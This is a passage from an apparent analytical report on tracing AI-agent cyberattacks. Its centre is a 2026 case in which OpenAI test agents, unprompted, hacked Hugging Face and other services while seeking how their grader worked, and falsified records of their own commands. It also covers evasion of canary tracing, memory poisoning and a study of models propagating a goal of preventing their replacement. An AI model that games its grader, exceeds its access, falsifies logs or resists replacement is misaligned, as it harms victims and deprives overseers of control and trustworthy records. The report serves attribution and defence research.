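| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data | Apparently no one |
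| 19 July | An alert reveals strange activity inside OpenAI's own network | Apparently no one |
| 20 July | The companies compare credentials, an account and a server name | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Everyone |

The companies' first public accounts did not match well. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had described entry through a malicious dataset, whereas OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and an unknown weakness. Later reports show that both described parts of the same attack, in which agents used leaked credentials to act as Hugging Face users and then uploaded the dataset. Such discrepancies are normal when a victim and an intruder's owner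 each see a different part of an intrusion. If the companies had been rivals, either could have used the mismatch to cast doubt on the other's account.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also invited the research organisations METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them, to look at the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board and some 1,300 transcripts, which included the text the models wrote while working through their tasks. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

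About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face had seen a swarm of temporary computers but still referred to "the agent" in its later timeline. It could reconstruct the commands from outside, but apparently not how many agents had sent them or how they divided the work. The investigators could not have established the number of agents or their division of work without records from the developer's side.

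The investigators also found that about 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. They could not exclude a small contribution from other models. OpenAI's July announcement had mentioned both models, but the transcripts let outsiders estimate their shares. To check that the transcripts covered the right agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

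The most important finding for attribution was that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, all or nearly all of the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks. Their instructions were to attack a target program through one specified weakness, with a warning that any other method would fail. Some agents received requests and assignments from other agents on the message board and may have treated these as instructions. As far as anyone has found, no outsider was sending those messages, so the attack still counts as an uninstructed action.

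Transcripts also changed the explanation of what the agents were after. Hugging Face inferred from the outside that they wanted the answers to the test, and OpenAI initially gave the same reason. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had the flags and seemed mostly to be looking for clues about how the automatic marking worked, because they expected the marker to reject a flag obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the marking program did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

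The evidence was incomplete and in places false. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the program that marked their work rather than people. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that had run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler falsification. Many transcripts also lacked small parts of an agent's activity, and none recorded the time of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.

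The investigators depended on OpenAI in several ways. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including one the company had asked for, but OpenAI alone set the dates the investigation would cover. Fortune (2026) reported that the request covered only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June but say that nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The attacks on OpenAI's own network after 13 July were out of scope, as were the company's safeguards and the quality of its internal inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

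That analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because three people could not read millions of words in six days. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They found no example of it misleading them on purpose, but could not rule that out. These weaknesses matter more for the account of the agents' reasoning than for the identity of the culprit, which rests on OpenAI's admission and the three matches with Hugging Face's evidence. Only Hugging Face supplied evidence from outside OpenAI, and its later timeline was not wholly independent because OpenAI contributed to it.

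### Who answers for an agent that nobody instructed?

Identifying the model and its owner did not settle who was responsible. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI's talk of an AI acting by itself took attention away from the company, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. He is right about the safeguards, but he also claimed that the agent had followed specific instructions in its prompt. Investigators later found that the prompts ruled out the methods the agents used, which counts against that claim. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, saw the attack as the most autonomous use of a language model in a cyber operation so far. Both views can be correct, because the agents chose the target themselves but could reach it only under conditions that OpenAI had chosen.

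Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and when The Record reported the admission, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its main law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that a student released in 1988, and described both as experiments that escaped the lab. If the culprit had been a stranger, the same evidence would probably have led to a search for a suspect to arrest.

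### Cases that came to light more slowly

The Hugging Face investigation exposed other intrusions that their victims may not have noticed. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI found these intrusions in its own records and was notifying the owners of the services. In such cases, the victim depends on the developer both to discover the intrusion and to identify the culprit.

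OpenAI also had to decide which events belonged together. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Dubach notes that OpenAI also described as separate the incidents involving Irregular, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI can make these distinctions easily because it holds the logs, but they are very hard for anyone else to check. Two unrelated tests by one company could easily look like a single campaign to an outsider.

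Hugging Face learned whose agents were responsible nine days after they first entered its production systems. An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. This came to light in August, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. Hugging Face had detected its intruder, preserved logs and gone public, so there was evidence to compare when OpenAI called. When a victim has not noticed an intrusion, tracing it depends on how soon the developer searches its records and passes on what it finds.

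Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its own agents had been involved in intrusions, whereas a case involving Google's Gemini became known through the press. Agents also probed US government websites. Foreign intelligence services probe government sites too, and their probes may look much the same, so a government that sees unexplained probing has to consider them as a possible source.

Tests by the UK institute suggest that an outsider could also encounter a misleading identity. Its testers counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and the agents took some of them under false identities. The institute could see that the agents were its own, but someone on the receiving end would have seen the false identity first and might have spent days investigating a person who did not exist. False flags are normally deliberate, but here the misleading evidence could arise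 without anyone planning a deception.

### Attribution without a cooperative developer

OpenAI's records and cooperation made the Hugging Face intrusion easier to trace. OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts and messages, recognised its own agents in them, told Hugging Face the same day and publicly admitted responsibility the day after. It then let outsiders examine some of the records. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on rented computers, no developer would have had transcripts, and probably nobody would have admitted responsibility. Hugging Face would have had only its record of 17,000 actions, two bystanders' accounts and a guess about the type of model.

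The 16 July disclosure shows how far a capable victim could get within three days of stopping an attack. With more time, Hugging Face might have traced the server name to OpenAI without help. But the name would have shown only that traffic had involved an OpenAI machine. OpenAI could have replied, truthfully or not, that an intruder had hijacked its agents or its server, and Hugging Face would have had no transcripts to check that claim against.

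Schneier thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face's evidence could have been identical apart from the name of the server. The Chinese company's true explanation would have been that hundreds of test agents had broken into an American firm, against their instructions, to find out how a program marked their answers. American officials would have had little reason to believe this without the transcripts.

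## How are hackers and states traced when AI agents do the work?

A hostile operator will not hand over records as OpenAI did, so investigators have to rely on whatever evidence the operator fails to hide. Four operations came to light in different ways between late 2025 and late 2026, and investigators claimed very different degrees of certainty about who ran them.

| Operation | How it came to light | Whom investigators blamed | Confidence claimed |
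|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | The model's developer noticed suspicious use of its programming agent | A group sponsored by the Chinese state | High |
| Attack on Taiwanese government systems, July 2026 | A security company reported it and the government confirmed it | Nobody officially, though many people suspected China | None |
| The Cairn hacker, September and October 2026 | The hacker left a control panel open to the internet | An unnamed "Chinese-speaking" hacker | The language only |
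| exploit_agent, November 2026 | The operator left a server open to the internet | Nobody, though the files contained Russian comments | None |

### Four operations run by agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code, and investigated for ten days, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). The operators had used the agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. They divided the work into small steps that looked legitimate and told the model it was routine security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only a handful of times per intrusion. It labelled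 the group GTG-1002. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to a study by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of how to detect AI attackers.

Anthropic was well placed to connect these intrusions because it had the accounts, the prompts and the agent's activity against every target, while each victim could observe only its own network. Such records can show what the account holders wanted and when they worked, but rarely who employed them. Anthropic worked with the authorities and may have had other evidence, but it published none that explains the link to the Chinese state.

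Critics in the security industry objected that Anthropic had released no server addresses, malware samples or similar traces. Other organisations could have searched their networks for these, and analysts could have compared them with the methods of known Chinese groups. Some critics also doubted that the model had done so much of the work by itself, and Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes made up passwords. The missing traces matter more for attribution, because the model's share of the work doesn't show who directed it. Neither objection shows that Anthropic was wrong, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word on who the sponsor was.

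In August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a July AI-assisted attack that the Israeli security company Dream had reported. According to SC Media, over roughly four days the attacker mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Many people suspected China, but the ministry did not say which country was responsible.

SC Media bases its suspicion of China on motive. China wants to control Taiwan, which has complained of Chinese cyberattacks for decades. But motive also pointed to Iraq in 1998, and the operators' methods did little to narrow the list of suspects. They used agent frameworks that anyone can download and guessed passwords from staff identifiers that an unprotected interface had exposed. Kevin Surace, the chief executive of the security company TokenCore, pointed out that people had still chosen the targets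 and set the objectives. The suspicion is reasonable because an intelligence service would have an obvious use for a map of government systems, but criminals also have a use for personnel records, which they sell.

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a hacking operation from the inside by searching the internet for copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents, that their users had accidentally left open to anyone. From about 2 October 2026 he found around two dozen that hackers were using, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The most active hacker had written instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. From 25 September this hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and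 Japan, and got into the sites of more than 100 companies.

Reuters could identify victims from the hacker's activity in Cairn, but the hacker remained anonymous. The hacker sought lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which suggests a thief rather than a spy. The instructions show only which language the hacker chose to write in, since people speak Chinese in many countries and anyone can ask a model for a translation. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* nevertheless describes the "Chinese-speaking" hacker as Chinese.

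Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes an operation that Google's security researchers found on an exposed server. The server ran a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after security updates to work out which flaw an update had fixed, then attacked sites through that flaw. The server also held data stolen from victims. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unknown how many of these sites the system breached.

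*Żywy haker już niepotrzebny. Google ujawnia nowy rodzaj cyberataku AI*, an article on the Polish site naTemat, quotes one of the Russian comments in a configuration file, an instruction to enter the access keys in the file, not in the chat. naTemat interpreted this as a human's command to the AI. It sounds more like an AI assistant's advice to its user, who would be the one tempted to paste keys into a chat. If a model wrote the comment, the Russian shows at most which language someone was using with it.

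Google did not name a culprit. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026) explains that the comments are not reliable evidence of the operator's origin. Realitatea's *Google* (2026) adds that they do not show that the Russian state directed the attack or that the attackers were in Russia. Yet naTemat's article said near the start that the attack probably came from Russia, and explained further down that Google had drawn no such conclusion.

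Exposed servers revealed two spying operations in the same period. The security company CloudSEK found an open folder belonging to Silent Lynx, a hacking group that spies on Central Asian governments. IntelFusions' *Exposed spy server reveals theft of Tajik defence files* (2026) reports that the folder contained more than a dozen gigabytes of tools and stolen documents, along with logs of the operator's AI agent from April to October. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, describes 66 AI-run operations that a "China-linked" operator launched from one exposed server. If VULONE did hack the operator, as the title claims, the accused could reply that VULONE had altered the evidence.

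### Why familiar clues are weaker

Analysts could once link intrusions by spotting tools that few people had. Many attackers now use the same free frameworks, which security testers also use legitimately. Google saw both criminals and suspected Chinese spies experimenting with these frameworks. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

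Later that month, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing public information. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the intruders had apparently used ARTEX. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation said that early indicators pointed to China, but no official has said who was responsible. ARTEX has many other users, so its presence isn't enough to identify the intruders.

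These frameworks are easy to notice for now, because the attackers care more about speed than stealth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google found they leave "recognizable identifiers" and traces in the code. These traces can help a defender recognise the framework, but not the person running it. The tool's author is unlikely to know either, since anyone can download it anonymously. Cairn's author, who uses the name "le1xia0", has said that the platform is for solving problems and that he does not intend harmful uses, according to HuffPost Greece (2026). Analysts may do better with groups that build their own frameworks, as Google found one Chinese-linked group doing, because a group that reuses its private framework again has a tool that few others possess.

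The choice of model is weak evidence too. Fagerland thought the Cairn hacker had used a mixture of China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, but TechRadar noted that this was difficult to determine. The Silent Lynx operator also used an agent based on DeepSeek. These choices reveal little about either operator's nationality, because DeepSeek has released models that anyone can download. Hugging Face also used a Chinese model, to investigate an attack by an American company's agents.

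Language was already easy to fake, and models make it easier. In August 2026 Google investigated a platform for running influence campaigns in Europe and the Middle East. The platform prompted models to copy local dialects and slang and to add deliberate typing errors, so that posts would not look automated. Attackers could use models in the same way to write text in a configuration file that points investigators to someone else.

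Working hours were a clue in the 2014 case against the Chinese officers, but they are less useful when an agent does the work. The Cairn hacker's agents typically worked on a site for about 23 hours before getting in. The times when the operator gives new instructions might still be informative, but investigators can see them only with the operator's or the model provider's records.

AI agents have also made skilled intrusions cheaper. When the Cairn hacker's agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, found a subtle flaw in it. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, said this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an amateur using other people's tools. He estimated that the hacker spent about $50 on model use for each successful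 intrusion. An analyst who saw only the break-in might reasonably have suspected an experienced team.

Developer logs are weakest as evidence when attackers use stolen access to models. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack agent that searched the internet for other people's unprotected AI services and used them to plan its work. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), this kept the operators anonymous, let them avoid bans by the model's provider and left strangers to pay. The operators no longer needed an account, even in a false name.

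In 2026 Google's incident responders dealt with several thefts of AI access, in which fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million. Thieves resell the access through underground shops known as "LLM Mixers". SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account through an exposed access token, switched on its AI services and applied for more graphics hardware. The provider's records would show these requests as coming from a genuine customer.

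CloudSEK discovered a more extreme case in November. In ten days, an unidentified attacker broke into more than 19,000 servers and stole more than 50,000 credentials, including 2,989 for AI services. According to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, the attacker used the stolen AI and cloud accounts to extend the campaign. CloudSEK also found nine access tokens for automated Telegram accounts. Eight of them belonged to victims, so an investigator who traced the accounts would mostly have found victims instead of the attacker.

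### What operators still leave behind

Operators still need a model, and those who use a company's service leave records with it. Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the group used Claude through accounts. Even when an account is stolen, the provider may have the operator's instructions and the network addresses that sent them. The addresses may lead only to another hijacked machine. The instructions are a newer kind of evidence, since a hacker working by hand rarely writes down what they plan to do next, while an agent's operator has to state at least the goal. How much the instructions reveal depends on the operator's habits, and a message of fewer than 100 characters shows little about the person who wrote it.

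Payments also leave evidence, although less of it as prices fall. Fagerland put the Cairn campaign's total cost at about $5,000. Investigators can't match that figure with a payment because it is an estimate, but at that price a large budget is no longer a sign of a state. Theft can still draw attention when it sharply raises the victim's bill, because the victim will ask the provider what happened. Renting graphics processors to run a private model leaves an invoice and usually a customer record, which investigators may be able to get from the hosting company. If the attacker buys the processors, the seller holds the evidence instead, but may not know what they are used for.

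The fullest accounts of hacking with AI agents have come from control panels and servers that operators left exposed online. Investigators could see tools, logs, stolen files and sometimes the operator's own notes, which would ordinarily require a search warrant or a spy. But this evidence comes mainly from careless operators. Nobody knows how many others run similar systems behind a password, and intelligence services presumably protect theirs better than criminals do, so the known cases may overstate the share of criminals among people who use agents for hacking.

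An open server can also show everything an operator did without revealing who they are. Fagerland had the Cairn hacker's instructions and could watch the agents work, but could identify only the hacker's language. CloudSEK got further because it could link the server to a group it already knew, Silent Lynx. But that name describes a set of related intrusions, and a government cannot tell from it which state, if any, gave the orders.

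The target may still be the best clue to a sponsor, if a person chose it. The Silent Lynx operator used one Tajik railway employee's login to take more than two thousand documents connected with the Ministry of Defence, on subjects such as air-defence cooperation and attaché postings. Few criminals could sell such documents. The operator had also prepared material for a campaign against Turkmenistan, so investigators could ask which state would be interested in all the targets.

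In other cases the attacker's method determines the targets. The attacker behind the November credential thefts watched public records of new security certificates to find newly launched applications, then checked each for a known flaw. The 19,000 victims had software and timing in common, and looking for a political reason behind the list would be a mistake. The interest in French websites seen on the exploit_agent server might be a preference or have a similar technical cause.

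### Tracing an agent through its model's provider

Investigators would depend less on mistakes if a victim could ask a model's provider whose agent was attacking them. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, designed and tested a way to do this. A victim sees what the agent does but not whose account it uses, or even which company hosts the model. The provider can see the account and the text that passes through the model, but not what the agent does elsewhere. A complaint about an attack therefore gives the provider no efficient way to find the right session among all those it is running.

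Chocron and colleagues want the agent itself to carry a searchable signal into the vendor's logs. They call this signal a canary, and the procedure works as follows:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority chooses canaries at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into something the agent will read, such as a reply to a scam message or a file on a server.
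2. The authority notes when the agent reads the text. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to every vendor taking part.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and looks for those containing enough of the canaries.
4. The vendor passes a ranked list of matches to the authority, or acts on them itself by warning, slowing or suspending the account.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be a distinctive string such as a made-up reference number. In their conversation and hacking tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every string that reached the vendor's model. But some agents strip or summarise web pages before passing them to the model, so the string may get lost. When a model summarised the pages, more than 60% of the canaries survived in each of the eight best positions.

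An operator who expects canaries can have another program reword everything before it reaches the vendor. To handle this, the authority uses characteristics that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation or the layout of a page. Each is common, so the vendor looks for a combination. The authority picks *k* characteristics from a list of *n*, and a session counts as a match if the vendor detects at least *m* of those *k*.

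In the conversation test, the authority used five of the 30 characteristics on the list, which allows 142,506 combinations. The vendor required three of the five. An operator who knew the list but not which five were used would have to remove 28 of the 30 from everything the agent read to be certain of escaping. Removing that many should make the agent worse at its job, since the researchers chose characteristics that matter to the task.

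The table shows the share of marked sessions that the vendor found when the authority used five characteristics. It required three of them for conversations and four for the web and hacking tests.

| Agent's task | Operator does nothing | Operator rewords everything | Operator knows the list and rewrites each listed characteristic | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
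| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking practice websites | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording did not help the operator much, but a scammer who knew which characteristics the vendor checked would have escaped about four times out of five. Checking nine characteristics raised the vendor's success against this targeted rewriting to 84.7%. With nine characteristics, the rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. In hacking tests with six characteristics, the rewriting cut the agent's success at breaking into the practice sites from 39% to 17%.

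An operator who also knows the vendor's threshold can ignore any input with too many of the listed characteristics. But ordinary inputs contain them too, and under the strictest settings the operator would have had to discard 84% of normal conversations, 46% of normal web pages and 43% of normal hacking sessions.

A match is not proof, mainly because some matches are false. If a vendor had 10,000 conversations running in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would flag about 150 innocent sessions along with the guilty one. Stricter settings reduced the rate to 0.2% but found only 79% of the marked conversations. They would still flag about 20 innocent sessions. If the agent kept coming back, the authority could repeat the test with new characteristics. An innocent account would match twice only about once in 4,400 cases if the errors were independent. They may not be, since someone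 with an unusual writing style could match repeatedly.

The experiments were also easier than real life in some ways. The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent ran on a small model, and nobody tried the search on a vendor's live logs. The false-match figures for hacking come from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Chocron and colleagues say the vendor should review a match before acting on it and set thresholds according to the harm a false match would do.

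The method works only if the victim can turn to an authority that vendors trust, and if vendors keep logs and search them on request. The authority may not know which vendor to ask, so it has to ask all of them. The method's advantage over asking a suspect for records is that the agent's operator does not need to cooperate.

Canaries could have helped Hugging Face. Chocron and colleagues cite that intrusion as an example of the gap between victim and vendor. They count any sufficiently long and unique text the agent read as a canary, so Hugging Face might have sent a few of its file names and timestamps to the main vendors on 16 July. OpenAI would have found them only if it searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts, but that would still have been quicker than waiting for an unrelated alarm.

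The method fails if the operator runs a model on private computers, because no vendor has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from the start. Using an open-weight model doesn't necessarily prevent tracing, because many people run such models through a hosting company, which can search its logs. If the attacker used stolen access, the search would lead to another victim's account. A reseller who mixes many customers' requests could make the attacker's even harder to identify.

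A vendor may also refuse to share its records. The design assumes vendors are honest, and Chocron and colleagues do not consider vendors that collude with the operator. Fagerland thought the Cairn hacker might be using DeepSeek, in which case an American authority might have had to ask a Chinese company for its records. If a state suspected of an attack controls the vendor, a reply of "no match found" is weak evidence.

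### Identity credentials and decoys

Agents could instead identify themselves before anything goes wrong. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend agent IDs for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. An agent ID is a lasting credential, sent with the agent's traffic, that the receiving system can verify cryptographically. The receiving system records which agent connected and what it did, so the operator of a damaged power station would have an agent's ID from which to start an investigation.

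A credential of this kind has to be hard to copy. In 2026, suspected North Korean hackers who had broken into cryptocurrency companies named the access tokens they created after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to make their activity blend in. A system that relied on names would have recorded the activity as Copilot's. If the system had required cryptographic credentials, the hackers would have had to steal a real one to pass as Copilot, and its owner would have looked responsible until somebody discovered the theft.

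For agent IDs to work, governments, standards bodies, agent suppliers and infrastructure owners would have to agree on compatible rules. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want them to do this before each company's own system becomes entrenched, and recommend that governments require or reward the use of IDs and prepare a way to compare records between organisations. Better privacy technology would also be necessary, since a permanent identifier would let many organisations track the same agent.

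The scheme would work best for operators who aren't trying to hide. A water utility could tell the same day whose agent had strayed into its network, which the Australian government could not do in the Medicare case. A criminal with a private model can leave the credential out, and its absence would be suspicious but would not identify the criminal. Infrastructure owners could refuse agents without a credential, but those agents might then pose as people using browsers.

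Honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract intruders, require less from other people. Any company can set one up, and nobody has a legitimate reason to break into it. Symantec captured the attack agent that ran on stolen models by offering it a fake AI service. The decoy received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. When the agent tried to use the service as its model, it sent its full instructions, including a list of about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

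Symantec therefore knew what the operators wanted the agent to do and that they had planned for it to act alone. This was direct evidence of an instruction, but Infosecurity Magazine's account names no operator. The addresses could belong to hijacked machines, and the instructions need not contain personal details. An operator with a private model would not have exposed its instructions this way, because its agent would not need to send them to a stranger's model.

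Decoys inside an ordinary network, known as honeypots, could still catch an agent that runs on a private model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building honeypots specifically for agents, with public funding for the research, and asking existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents. A honeypot could record an agent's actions, and the agent's speed or reactions might reveal that no human was at the keyboard. It would also be a good place for an authority to plant a canary, because Chocron and colleagues' method requires knowing exactly when the agent reads it. But if the model is private, the canary ends up in logs that only the agent's operator can read.

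Attackers can also spread their work across several providers, so that each provider sees only part of the operation. The exploit_agent system had connections to several outside models as well as local ones, and a lone hacker used both Claude Code and an OpenAI model against Mexican government bodies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange in which AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool warnings and coordinate responses. It would help most when every provider involved in an attack belonged to it.

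All these methods are more promising for catching criminals and tracing accidents than for identifying states. A criminal may prefer to rent or steal access to the best models, and a company whose own agent misbehaves usually has records. An intelligence service can afford its own hardware, run an open-weight model on it and keep the logs secret. To identify such a service, investigators would again have to rely on its mistakes, its choice of target, and informers or intercepted communications, the kinds of evidence that identified the GRU and Turla.

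## How could investigators tell an accident from an instruction?

Investigators who have found the agent that did the damage and can examine its records still have to find out why it acted. An operator may have instructed it to cause the harm, or an outsider may have hijacked it. Someone may have trained a backdoor into the model, which is a deliberate flaw that makes it misbehave when it meets a particular input. If none of these happened, the action was uninstructed. The victim's records can look the same in all four cases because they show only what the agent did. Investigators also need to know what went into the agent, including its instructions, the text it read, its memory and its training.

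| Cause | Evidence that would support it | Why that evidence may be missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **An operator's instruction** | A prompt or message from the operator that orders the act | The operator can delete it, or put the order in a file that the agent reads later |
| **Hijacking by an outsider** | An outsider's text that the agent read before it changed course | The agent may have stored the text in its memory weeks earlier |
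| **A flaw deliberately trained into the model** | Misbehaviour that appears only with a particular input, and training records that show who put it there | Without that input, the model may behave normally |
| **Uninstructed behaviour** | Clean instructions and inputs, and the same behaviour in repeated runs | Gaps in the records may hide one of the other causes |

Uninstructed behaviour is the hardest of the four explanations to prove, because investigators establish it mainly by ruling out the other three. A developer that has lost part of a transcript can honestly report that it found no instruction, even if the missing part contained one.

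### Prompts, messages and what the agent read

The operator's task prompt is the obvious place to look for an instruction. If it orders the attack and investigators can show that the operator wrote it, they need little else. A prompt that doesn't mention the victim is less conclusive, because the operator may have ordered the attack later. A prompt can also make harm more likely without ordering it. The prompts in ExploitGym, the test in the Hugging Face case, allow only one method, which the test's makers estimate cannot work on 30–40% of the programs. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and that this search led them to the shared message board.

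Agents also take instructions from one another. Of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour, 25 seemed to have received an assignment from another agent. Investigators then have to trace the instructions back to their first author, who could be an intruder. The names on the messages would not identify that author, since anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had posted as another by mistake, and agents began to sign messages cryptographically. A signature could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not who held the key. Wijk and colleagues got better evidence by matching messages with the transcripts of the agents that had written them. A message that matched no transcript would have been a reason to look for an outsider, although gaps in the transcripts could also explain it.

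To find a hijacking, investigators have to check what the agent read as well as what it did. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent checking why a user called Bob cannot log in. In the support logs it reads an entry from a fake address claiming that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent changes its plan, gives Bob administrator rights and records in its memory that he has them. In a later session it trusts Bob's requests because of that note. Investigators who looked only at the later session would see an agent following its own records. They would have to go back to the first session to see that its plan changed just after it read the fake entry.

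### When poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

An agent's memory consists of notes and documents it can retrieve in later sessions. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that stored information can become dangerous when an agent reuses it with more authority than it had at first. For example, an agent might save a remark from an e-mail as a note, then turn the note into a rule. They therefore want investigators to trace the information's influence back to the point where its role changed, because blocking the harmful action may leave its cause in memory.

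Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, tested whether existing methods could recognise this kind of attack. They built a team of three AI agents that shared a document store and retrieved company policies, summarised them and wrote reports for managers. The researchers then added documents to the store, one at a time. Each looked like an ordinary policy but led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that data-protection rules prohibited. An attacker would need only permission to upload a document. Two safety filters, one of them trained to detect poisoned memory, flagged none of the 70 test documents. In a longer test of the 14 strongest documents, the harm reached its full extent within five sessions and persisted through all 20.

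Ahad and colleagues took 64 failures, all caused by a planted document, and applied three existing methods for working out why a group of agents failed. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's abstract states that "the attribution system" attributed every failure to the model, but this is true of only one method. Ahad and colleagues expect an organisation with an ambiguous result to retrain the model anyway and leave the document in place, but they did not test this.

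Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that an audit of the model cannot distinguish poisoned memory from misalignment, in which the model itself pursues aims its developer did not intend. The proof is less general than it sounds, because the logs it describes include the documents the agents retrieved, and an investigator could read them and ask who had uploaded each one. With the main model tested, the agents cited the planted document as their authority in their written reasoning in 59 of 65 cases. That is a strong lead, but investigators might be unable to trace the document further because the store did not record where documents came from. An organisation that recorded the source of each document at upload would be much better placed to identify the attacker.

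Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and assume that every malicious memory came from an outsider. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) prompted 11 leading models to act as if they were misaligned, in 20 scenarios, and tested whether they could pass a bad goal to their later sessions. When the prompt stated a goal outright, such as preventing the model's own replacement, the models passed it on in 58% of runs. When a weaker prompt described only values, they succeeded in 18%. Without the memory tool, agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions and succeeded in 11% of runs. The goals could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work.

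The experiment does not show how often models do this by themselves, since the researchers supplied the misaligned goals. But it means a malicious note alone does not establish a hijacking. Investigators also need to know which session wrote the note, whose account was in use and what the agent had read beforehand. If those records have expired, a note that an agent wrote for itself may look just like one an intruder planted.

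### Repeating the run

Investigators can test an explanation by restoring the agent's model, prompt, memory and tools, then changing one of them at a time. Ahad and colleagues used this approach to find planted documents:

1. Run the agents several times with their memory intact, to confirm that the harm happens again.
2. Remove the document that they retrieve most often, and run them again.
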